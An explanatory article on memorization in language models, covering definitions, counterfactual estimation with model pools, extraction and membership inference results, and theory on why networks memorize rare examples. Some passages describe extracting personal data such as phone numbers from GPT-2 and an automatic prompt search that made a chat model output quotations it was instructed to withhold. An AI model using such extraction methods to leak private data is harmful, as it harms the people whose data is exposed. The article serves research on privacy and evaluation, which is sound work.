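# Memorization in language models and what it shows about data extraction, benchmark contamination and unlearning

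## What does it mean for a language model to memorize?

A language model is a neural network that learns to assign probabilities to text from a very large collection of documents. Most of what it learns is general, such as spelling, grammar, arithmetic and facts repeated on thousands of pages, but some is particular, such as the wording of one web page or one person's address. Memorization usually refers to the particular part, but researchers agree on little beyond that. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports that the field has no universally accepted definition. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting.

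### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "2 + 2 =", a competent model gives "4" nearly all the probability. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding).

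The probability of a whole passage follows from the chain rule of probability theory. The chance of two tokens in a row is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and every further token adds one more factor. For a passage of n tokens after a prompt p:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid p,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This product is exact because each factor is conditioned on all the tokens before it, but it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, sampling will produce the entire passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, about three attempts in five succeed. Greedy decoding, by contrast, always reproduces the passage if the correct token is the most probable one at every step, even if its probability is never higher than 0.4.

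The loss for a passage is the negative logarithm of the product above, or equally the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities. A low loss means that the model found the passage likely. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss over the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that this objective favours memorization, because a network that stored the right next token for every prefix in its training set would have an optimal loss. Large models do not reach that optimum, but they do memorize some individual passages very well. Many people assumed that they memorized next to nothing because their average loss on training text is close to their average loss on new text, but an average does not show how low the loss is on individual passages.

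Language models are usually trained in two phases. Pretraining, the longer phase, uses web pages, books and code. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The parameters take up about 32 gigabytes and the text about 7 terabytes, so the model cannot store most of the text word for word. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, such as patient records or support tickets, often with several passes over the same examples.

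### Two correct answers

Suppose a model completes "2 + 2 =" with "4", and completes a sentence about a private person with that person's phone number. Both outputs are correct, and both may match the training data character for character. But the model could have produced the "4" without training on that line, because it could have learned addition from countless other sums. It could only have learned the phone number from the one page that contains it. Without that page, the model would have to guess, with a one in ten million chance of getting seven random digits right.

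Memorization is a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues graded it by the number of training documents that contain a string, and considered it more serious when there were fewer. When they gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, a street address in San Francisco, it supplied a correct zip code. No rule yields that code, so the model must have stored it, but it may have learned it from any of many pages. GPT-2 also output one individual's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address, which is a more serious case because those details appeared in very few documents.

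*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this contrast in a controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned small models on invented dossiers of job applicants to produce each applicant's "portal number". A hidden rule computed this number from six details in the dossier, and the researchers varied only how hard the rule was to learn. They then tested the models with just the applicant's name and application number, so the models could not derive the portal number and had to recall it. With the easiest rule, the models had learned to derive the numbers and had memorized almost none of them by the point where a practitioner would normally stop training. When the rule was too hard to find, the models could lower their loss only by memorizing each applicant's number, and they did so.

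### Members, non-members and predictability

A member is a text that was in a model's training data, and a non-member is one that was not. The web contains many near-copies, which blur this distinction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a text as a non-member only if the training data holds no close variant of it either. A model can memorize only members, but it can also produce non-members that are easy to guess.

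Predictability, in this sense, is how likely a capable model is to produce a text it never trained on. It is near its maximum for the "4" and near zero for the phone number, but for ordinary prose it is hard to judge by eye. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which may well yield "John Doe" even if the model has stored no such sentence, because the name is a common placeholder. To account for this, they divide the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older criterion had labelled memorized were merely common by this standard. However, the ratio doesn't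 show why a continuation is common. A stock notice copied onto thousands of pages may also score low, even though the model must have learned its wording from the training data.

Predictability also depends on the learner. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn to recite a German paragraph perfectly. The English speaker has memorized more, because the German speaker could have predicted many of the words anyway.

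### Four definitions

| Definition | A training text counts as memorized when | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | models trained with the text predict it better, on average, than models trained without it | many trained models, and control over their training data |
| Extraction-based | some prompt makes the model output the text | one model, and the training data to confirm the match |
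| Compression-based | the model makes a shorter encoding of the text possible | one model, the text, and a reference for how short it should be |
| Membership-based | the model's behaviour gives away that the text was in the training data | for strong tests, many reference models; known members and non-members to measure the errors |

The counterfactual definition fits the phone number and the sum most directly, but applying it requires training many models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended it from image classification to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Nobody can train hundreds of versions of a commercial model that took months to train once.

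Extraction needs only the finished model. The standard version, discoverable extraction, feeds the model the start of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues the passage word for word. Satvaty and colleagues note that a model can also reveal a person's phone number in a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data, which a word-for-word check will miss.

A text with probability P can be compressed to about −log₂ P bits, so seven random digits take about 23 bits. If a trained model gives the right number a probability of one half, one bit is enough, and the other 22 must be in the model. Completing "2 + 2 =" with "4" saves almost no bits relative to a reference model that represents general knowledge, because the reference model predicts the "4" just as well. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorization as the bits saved relative to the reference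 model, and they add up these savings over random data to estimate how many bits a network can hold. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use a cruder measure of compression. They search for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a text, and call the text memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text.

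Membership inference, the last of the four, means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It can work even when the text's effect on the model is far too weak for the model to reproduce any of it.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that most of these measures compare the probability that the model gives a text with the probability that some reference gives it, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorization. They also warn that a high score on one measure is evidence only of memorization as that measure defines it.

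The extraction-based and counterfactual definitions can give very different answers for the same text, such as a software licence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a search for memorized documents in the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. A document passed the test if the model, given its first 25 tokens, produced the next 25, and licences and other boilerplate passed especially often. A licence that passes is memorized by the extraction-based definition, but each copy of it is hardly memorized by the counterfactual definition, because a model trained without that copy still trains on all the others. Extraction-type measures rise with repetition, but Zhang and colleagues found that the counterfactual score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39) among news articles with at least one near-duplicate.

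Ghosh and colleagues found the same reversal within one training set-up. They trained a model on an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared with different frequencies. By a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, in epoch 6, and the others in epochs 10 and 12. The order was reversed when they instead compared the model with one trained without the string in question. The dispute over the licence is resolved once it is clear whether one copy or all of them should be removed. This distinction doesn't matter for a phone number that appears on a single page, because there is only one copy to remove.

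### Why extraction and memorization come apart

A model can memorize more of a text than anyone could practically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that had *The Da Vinci Code* in its training data, to score the entire novel in windows of 50 tokens. Their baseline was a book by the same author published after the model's training ended. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel had a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

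The product formula explains the gap. A 50-token window that just meets the researchers' criterion has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, or about 38% per token. No comparable window of the later book reached that probability once they had removed its quotations from older works. But sampling such a window even once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

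Membership inference shows the same gap. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently classified as part of a small model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but extracting even the easiest of them would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

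A model can also fail to output memorized text because it has been instructed not to. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused to give them. An automatic search then found a few tokens that still made the model output the quotation. The instruction had changed the model's output without changing its parameters.

The opposite error is to treat all reproduced text as memorized. A capable model can repeat a paragraph when asked, whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 3,000 texts from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and found equal rates of reproduction. Less obvious procedures have the same problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues search for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given text. Their method succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper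 and colleagues also made it work, on the same model, for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after training had ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this procedure cannot show that it did.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists texts that a model still completed exactly after they were filtered out of its training data, including a run of calendar dates, the alphabet, and the US presidents with their terms of office. The dates and the alphabet are much like "2 + 2 =". The presidents are more like a zip code, which a model has to store but need not learn from any particular page. Some researchers conclude from such cases that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues think this goes too far, partly because near-copies of the filtered texts may have stayed in the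 training data. They recommend running the same test on members of the training data and on similar non-members, which seems the better lesson to draw. This comparison matters most for short texts. With continuations of only ten tokens, one model reproduced non-members about a quarter as often as members.

### Four questions about a missing model

People make four kinds of practical claim about memorization. Each is about the model that training would have produced without certain data, and that model usually does not exist.

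- Extraction: would a model that had never trained on this passage have produced it just as readily?
- Privacy: how different could the model have been if one person's data had been left out? Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, limits the answer in the worst case.
- Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data: what would the model have scored if it had met the benchmark for the first time in the test?
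- Unlearning, the attempt to remove data or knowledge from a finished model: does the model now behave like one trained from the start without that material?

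## How is the effect of a single training example measured?

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training text is to train the same model again without it and compare the two models. One comparison is rarely enough, because the network starts from random parameters and is usually trained on the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce slightly different models, and the effect of a single text is often smaller than that difference. To isolate the text's effect, researchers have to average over many runs with the text and many without it.

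Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated how many training runs it would take to measure the effect of every training example on an image classifier. Measuring one example's effect with a standard error of σ takes about 1/σ² runs without that example. Measuring all n examples this way takes about n/σ² runs, or about five million for 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1.

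### One pool of models for every example

Their solution was to train a pool of models, each on a random subset of the data. Any given example is in some of the subsets and missing from the others, so the pool already contains models trained with it and models trained without it. For the next example, the researchers regroup the same models by whether their subsets included it, so they don't have to train new ones.

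Zhang and colleagues used such pools to estimate the counterfactual memorization of a training text x, which they write as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training algorithm A produces from it, and M measures how well that model predicts x. The first term averages M over models trained with x, and the second over models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens and counted how often its most probable next token was right.

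The number of models needed no longer grows with the number of examples. Feldman and Zhang proved that with t models, the expected squared error for any example is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where p is the share of the data in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. The first two terms are the sampling errors of the two averages, and the third covers the small chance that too few models fall on one side. For the ImageNet image collection they trained 2,000 models, each on 70% of the data. The bound then comes to about 0.0024, which means a typical error of at most 0.05.

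The estimate applies to models trained on 70% of the data, not on all of it. Larger subsets would be closer to the full dataset but would leave fewer models trained without a given example.

### A worked example

Suppose six models are each trained on a random half of a set of documents. Two of the documents are ten-token sentences: a polite closing line that appears in many letters, and an odd sentence about a heron that ate somebody's left glove. The invented figures below show the share of each sentence's tokens that each model predicts correctly.

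| Model | Trained on the polite line? | Accuracy on it | Trained on the heron sentence? | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | yes | 0.8 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | no | 0.3 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | no | 0.2 |
| 4 | no | 0.9 | yes | 0.7 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | yes | 0.9 |
| 6 | no | 0.8 | no | 0.1 |

For the polite line, models 1 to 3 average 0.87 and models 4 to 6 average 0.83, so its score is about 0.03. For the heron sentence, models 1, 4 and 5 average 0.8 and the other three average 0.2, so its score is 0.6. Models trained on the polite line predict it slightly better than models trained on the heron sentence predict that one, but only the heron sentence was memorized much. Comparing a single pair of models can mislead. In the table, model 4 predicts the polite line better than model 2 does, even though only model 2 trained on it.

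Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that two models trained on complementary halves of a dataset give an unbiased but noisy estimate. To find out how many models are enough, Zhang and colleagues compared how separate pools of models ranked the texts. The agreement began to level off at about 96 models per pool, well below the 400 they used.

### Which texts scored high

The researchers applied the method to about two million documents each from RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English Wikipedia. The highest scores were for text that looked least like ordinary English prose, such as tables, lists, multilingual passages and text in capital letters. An old announcement all in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork soup scored 0.58. Reports of particular events had the next highest scores. For example, an article about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Two notices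 about new stock options, nearly identical except for the company and the prices, scored below 0.04.

The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. So a low score can mean either that a text was easy to predict without training on it or that the models failed to learn it. Researchers can tell which only by looking at the two averages separately.

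The size of the effect in these experiments is now mainly of historical interest. The models had about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, although they began to overfit after about five passes. By the end, all but 0.5% of the news articles had scored above 0.1 at some point. Large models usually train on most of their data once or a few times, so their scores should be much lower.

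### Influence on other texts

The same pool of models can show how training on x changes the prediction of a different text x′. The formula stays the same, except that M now measures performance on x′. Zhang and colleagues call the result counterfactual influence. Counterfactual memorization is the special case in which x and x′ are the same text.

Most of the held-out news articles examined received almost no influence from any single training document. Most of the exceptions were near-copies of a training document. In one pair, with an influence of 0.38, the training and test articles were the same page collected twice, from addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". A news agency story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI had an influence of 0.12 on the version that another website published. A report of an ice hockey game had an influence of 0.07 on a differently worded report of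 the same game. The researchers saw no connection between documents when the influence was below 0.02.

Among documents with memorization scores above 0.4, the largest influence on any held-out article dropped markedly. Many of these strongly memorized documents were low-quality text that a model could predict only by memorizing it, and that did not help it predict anything else.

### What larger experiments can measure

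Hayes and colleagues have since used the same design on a much larger scale to test a membership inference attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts. These models are still far smaller than commercial ones, and the obvious shortcuts can fail badly. Feldman and Zhang tried training an image network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, while full retraining had found 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so none of the models had truly been trained without a given image.

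A second limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. The score is an average over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure and not one finished model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call it architectural memorization for this reason. A particular model may have memorized a person's address from its training data even if most models trained in the same way would not have.

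Lesci and colleagues estimate the effect within a single run, using a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. They take a group of texts that the model trained on at step g and measure their average log-probability just before that step and at a later checkpoint c. Some of the increase comes from the model's general improvement. To remove that part, they subtract the increase on held-out texts over the same period:

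$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

The bar stands for an average over texts, and ∞ marks texts the model never trained on. If the log-probability rose by 30 on the training texts and by 25 on the held-out texts, the estimated effect of training would be 5. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

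This made it possible to study the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints, without any further training. But the estimates were only averages for groups of texts. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so each estimate covered all the training data between two checkpoints, represented by a sample of 100 texts.

Another approach is to insert texts into the training data at random. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model's training data also included book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly chose whether to insert each text and how many times, up to 256, so the texts they left out are a fair comparison for the ones they inserted.

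Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure during a late stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched thousands of pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which one of each pair to insert. They compared the resulting model with the institute's released run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, making each token about 2% more probable.

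The coin toss was needed because arXiv papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token, probably because most of the inserted text consisted of other arXiv papers. Training on a particular arXiv paper added only another 0.023 nats. If the researchers had compared the two models only on the inserted documents, they would have overstated the average effect about twofold. Even with matched partners, the differences varied so much from pair to pair that the average is a poor estimate of the effect for any one document. In about 15% of pairs, the document left out gained more probability than the one inserted.

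In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) came closest to measuring what one example does, although they used small models. They trained 32 copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch, in sets identical bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch with one containing a chosen 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage had a lower loss on it than models given a different passage, by 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for another. The result held for all eight random seeds.

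Neither difference was detectable at the end of training. For the first passage, this is reasonable evidence that the effect had faded, since the experiment could have detected a difference as small as 0.025. For the second, it could only have detected a difference of at least 0.079, so the original effect might have persisted unnoticed. The final parameters were far from those of the model trained without the insertion, at 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. This distance was about the same when the inserted text was random characters, so it is a poor measure of what a model has memorized.

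### Near-duplicates hide the effect

If one near-duplicate is removed from the training data, a model can still learn similar text from the others, just as it can learn a software licence from its remaining copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Most of the records were unique, but 100 had four extra versions, each with one token of the answer changed.

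Removing a unique record raised the loss on it by 1.41 on average, while removing a record with near-duplicates raised it by only 0.50. But when prompted with the questions, the models reproduced the answers from records with near-duplicates much more closely. Those answers scored 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.07 for answers from unique records.

Each version had a 50% chance of being in any training set, so a model trained without one version still had at least one of the other four in 15 cases out of 16. Because a single record's score doesn't show this, Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at how much every training record influences the text. The largest influence was about nine times the second largest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times the second largest for a record with near-duplicates.

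### A substitute without retraining

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have looked for references that a finished model can supply. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using the loss on equally frequent strings that the model did not train on, which is practical in their artificial language but harder for web text. The prior-aware metric of Tiwari and colleagues, from February 2026, instead uses other prefixes as the reference. They count a continuation s of a prefix p as memorized if it passes two tests:

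$$P(s\mid p)>m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The first test discards text that the model is unlikely to output. The researchers set m to 0.01 for four-token continuations and 0.0001 for fifty-token ones. They estimated P(s), the general probability of the continuation, by averaging over 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They set n to the average ratio for a short list of stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

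The researchers checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on 50 Wikipedia passages, retraining a small GPT-2 without each passage in turn. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratio accounted for about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores. They describe the ratio as a way to rank texts, not as a calibrated replacement for those scores.

On larger models, the metric most often reclassified four-token continuations as common when they were names of people, places and organisations. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% of those that passed the first test counted as common. The ratio was 2.9 for a phrase about a tributary of Saginaw Bay and 3,358 for one about "misguided members of the Autonomie Club".

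The metric omits the comparison with a model that never trained on the text. A high ratio shows that the continuation depends on its prefix, but this can happen without memorization. After "17 × 23 =", a capable model will produce "391", which is very improbable after almost any other prefix. The ratio would be high even if the model had worked out the product. Counterfactual memorization would be close to zero, because models trained without that line would give the same answer. The same problem arises when a rare name appears earlier in the prompt and the model only has to copy it.

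The metric can also understate memorization. Training on a passage can make its continuation more probable after every prefix, which raises P(s) and lowers the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues saw signs of this among the most strongly memorized passages. They also warn that the threshold n does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives, and that the method needs prefixes from the original training data. They have not yet adapted the method to models trained further to follow instructions, which are most of the models people use.

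## Why do networks memorize, and do they have to?

Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers. A typical network labels 95% to 100% of its training images correctly, but often only 50% to 80% of new ones. It even reproduces mistaken labels, which it can only do by memorizing them. The networks that fitted nearly all their training images also gave the best results on new ones, although the textbook account treats fitting oddities as a fault that makes a model more complex without improving its predictions.

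*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposes that when data contains many rare cases, a learner that does not memorize them makes more mistakes on new data. Feldman meant memorizing only the label, such as "bird", not the image. He measured this with counterfactual memorization, which is scored by how often models give an image its recorded label. The average score over the training set almost exactly equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so a network that scores 100% on training images and 70% on new ones has an average memorization score of about 0.3.

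### The long-tail argument

Suppose the class "bird" consists of many subpopulations, such as one species in flight or another half hidden by leaves. A few are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. The learner does not know in advance how common each one is. Feldman also assumes that the learner often cannot reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

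Any dataset of this kind contains singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulation. Some come from subpopulations that make up about one case in n, where n is the size of the dataset. These subpopulations are likely to come up again when people use the model, so the singletons' labels are worth memorizing. Other singletons come from subpopulations so rare that the model will practically never meet them again. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example.

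A simplified version of one of Feldman's examples shows why memorizing can reduce error. Take 1,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations that each account for one case in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each account for one in a million. The dataset will contain about 684 singletons, which are examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. About 184 come from the more common subpopulations and 500 from the very rare ones. The subpopulations behind the 184 account for 18.4% of future cases, and those behind the 500 account for only 0.05%. A learner that guesses the labels for all of these cases will be wrong half the time, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error. Memorizing only the 184 would remove nearly all of that added error, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the other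 500, so it does best by memorizing all 684.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. The learner should memorize a singleton's recorded label as long as it is more likely to be correct than any other label, even though some of these labels will be wrong. It has no such reason to memorize a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation, because the other examples show what the label should have been.

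### What each unfitted example costs

Feldman's theorem puts a number on this. For any learning algorithm A,

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ mislabels}\big]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same data, and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. A model that mislabels that one example will also mislabel the rest of its subpopulation, which adds τ₁ to the model's error on average.

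Feldman's numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples (8,500) are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons will mislabel nine in ten of them, or 7,650. Multiplying 7,650 by τ₁ gives an excess error of about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable 15%.

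The accuracy a model loses by not memorizing singletons depends on subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. If every subpopulation were much more common or much rarer than that, there could still be many singletons, but ignoring them would barely reduce accuracy because nearly all of them would be useless. The argument also requires that what a model learns from one image carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proved this for some linear classifiers under conditions on the data, but for neural networks he could only argue that it was likely.

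### Removing the memorized images

Feldman and Zhang used the pools of models described in the previous section to test the theory on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They trained new networks without the images that had high memorization scores and compared them with networks trained without an equal number of randomly chosen images. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for random removal. In MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples, the networks memorized far fewer labels, as the theory predicts.

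The 0.8-point difference is modest, and it does not isolate the effect of memorization, because removing an image also removes anything general a network could have learned from it. But the removed images included mislabelled ones, which probably did not help accuracy, so the atypical but correctly labelled images may have helped more than the average removed image did.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers looked for memorized training images whose inclusion in training raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended this strongly on just one training image.

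They then removed the training images in CIFAR-100's pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained a network on the rest. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This fits the theory's prediction that a memorized example helps with a few similar cases and hardly affects the others. Part of the benefit was an artefact of how people had collected the images, since the strongest effects almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

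The evidence from text is less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on news articles, the most strongly memorized documents had little influence on any held-out article. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that a good learner will memorize useless singletons along with useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, likewise notes that networks probably memorize all rare examples, although only some help with any test case. A high memorization score is therefore no evidence that the memorized text was useful. Memorization may also have benefits that a search for similar pairs would miss. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

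### Storing whole examples

Storing one label out of 1,000 takes at most 10 bits, far less than storing an image or a page of text. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) asked when an accurate learner must store the rest of a training example as well as its label, including useless details. They constructed artificial tasks in which every accurate learner must do this, whatever its algorithm.

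One of these is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example identifies the subpopulation and gives the first part of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. At test time, the learner gets the first part of the same string, cut off somewhere else. It can find the next bit in the training example if that example was long enough. Otherwise it can only guess, because the strings of the other subpopulations are unrelated. The tested bit may be at any position, so the learner has to keep every bit it was given.

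For a single subpopulation with one training example, a model whose error is ε above the minimum must contain at least this many bits of information about the example:

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1-h(2\varepsilon)\big),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here d is the length of the hidden string, and (d+1)/2 is the average length of a training example, counting the bit to be predicted. With d = 999, the average example has 500 bits. The lowest possible error is about 25%, because the training example is too short about half the time, and the model then guesses wrong half the time. A model with 26% error must contain at least 429 of the 500 bits.

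So far, all the stored bits are useful. Brown and colleagues add useless information by randomly flipping some of the bits in each example. The flipped bits carry no information about the hidden string, but a learner with one example cannot tell which bits were flipped. They proved that as a model's error approaches the minimum, the model must contain nearly all the information in the singletons, including the flipped bits. When there are as many examples as subpopulations and the subpopulations are equally common, about 37% of the examples are singletons.

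Their other task is to sort items into clusters. The members of a cluster share a few fixed features, and their other features are random. A learner that has only one example from a cluster cannot distinguish the fixed features from the random ones, so it has to store a large share of both. The researchers trained logistic regression models and simple neural networks on such data, then tried to reconstruct these single examples from the models' outputs alone. On average, they recovered more than 97% of their bits.

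In the string task, as in language modelling, the model continues a text from its beginning, and the text mixes useful information with irrelevant details. But the hidden strings have nothing in common, while sentences share grammar, vocabulary and facts that let a model predict much of a page it has never trained on. Brown and colleagues' tasks are therefore a better model of phone numbers than of ordinary prose. The researchers acknowledge that treating subpopulations as independent is a significant simplification for language, but they expect weaker results to hold without it.

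The theorem also cannot describe a whole web-scale training run. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier could not store even a third of its training text, however well compressed. Either web text is much more redundant than the artificial tasks, or such models are far from the best possible accuracy, and probably both.

### More examples, less memorization

The bound for these tasks applies only to subpopulations with a single training example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) analyzed subpopulations with more than one. In their basic problem, a learner gets n examples, each with d features, from one cluster and must then distinguish new members of the cluster from background points.

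The proof uses mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The model has no information about a new member of the cluster except what it learned from the training examples, and these have little in common with the new member. The result is an inequality with a small factor ρ:

$$I(\text{model};\text{new member})\;\le\;\rho\cdot I(\text{model};\text{training examples})$$

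To classify new members of a cluster accurately, the model needs at least some fixed amount of information about them, so it must contain on the order of 1/ρ bits about the training examples. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, ρ is roughly n/d, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features, so the requirement is roughly d/n bits. It remains on this order even after subtracting what the model legitimately learned about the cluster as a whole. With 10,000 features, the model must memorize on the order of 10,000 bits from one example, but only about 1,000 bits in total from ten. In the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example. Simple algorithms come close to these minimums.

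The theorem doesn't contradict the finding that repeated text is easier to extract, because it is about examples that vary independently. A model trained on ten different reports of an event can learn what they have in common and drop the wording of each one, but it has no way to separate the event from the wording if all ten are copies of the same report.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that memorization can be necessary for a reason unrelated to rare subpopulations. It studies problems in which the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. These problems are much simpler than training a neural network. Getting within ε of the lowest possible loss takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The paper constructs a problem in which, for every learner this accurate, there is a data distribution on which an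 adversary can confidently identify on the order of 1/ε² of the training examples, while rarely flagging an example that was not in the training data. A learner that uses as little data as possible therefore reveals that a constant fraction of it was used for training. This measure counts at most one bit per example, for whether it was in the training data, so the result doesn't show that anyone could recover the example's contents.

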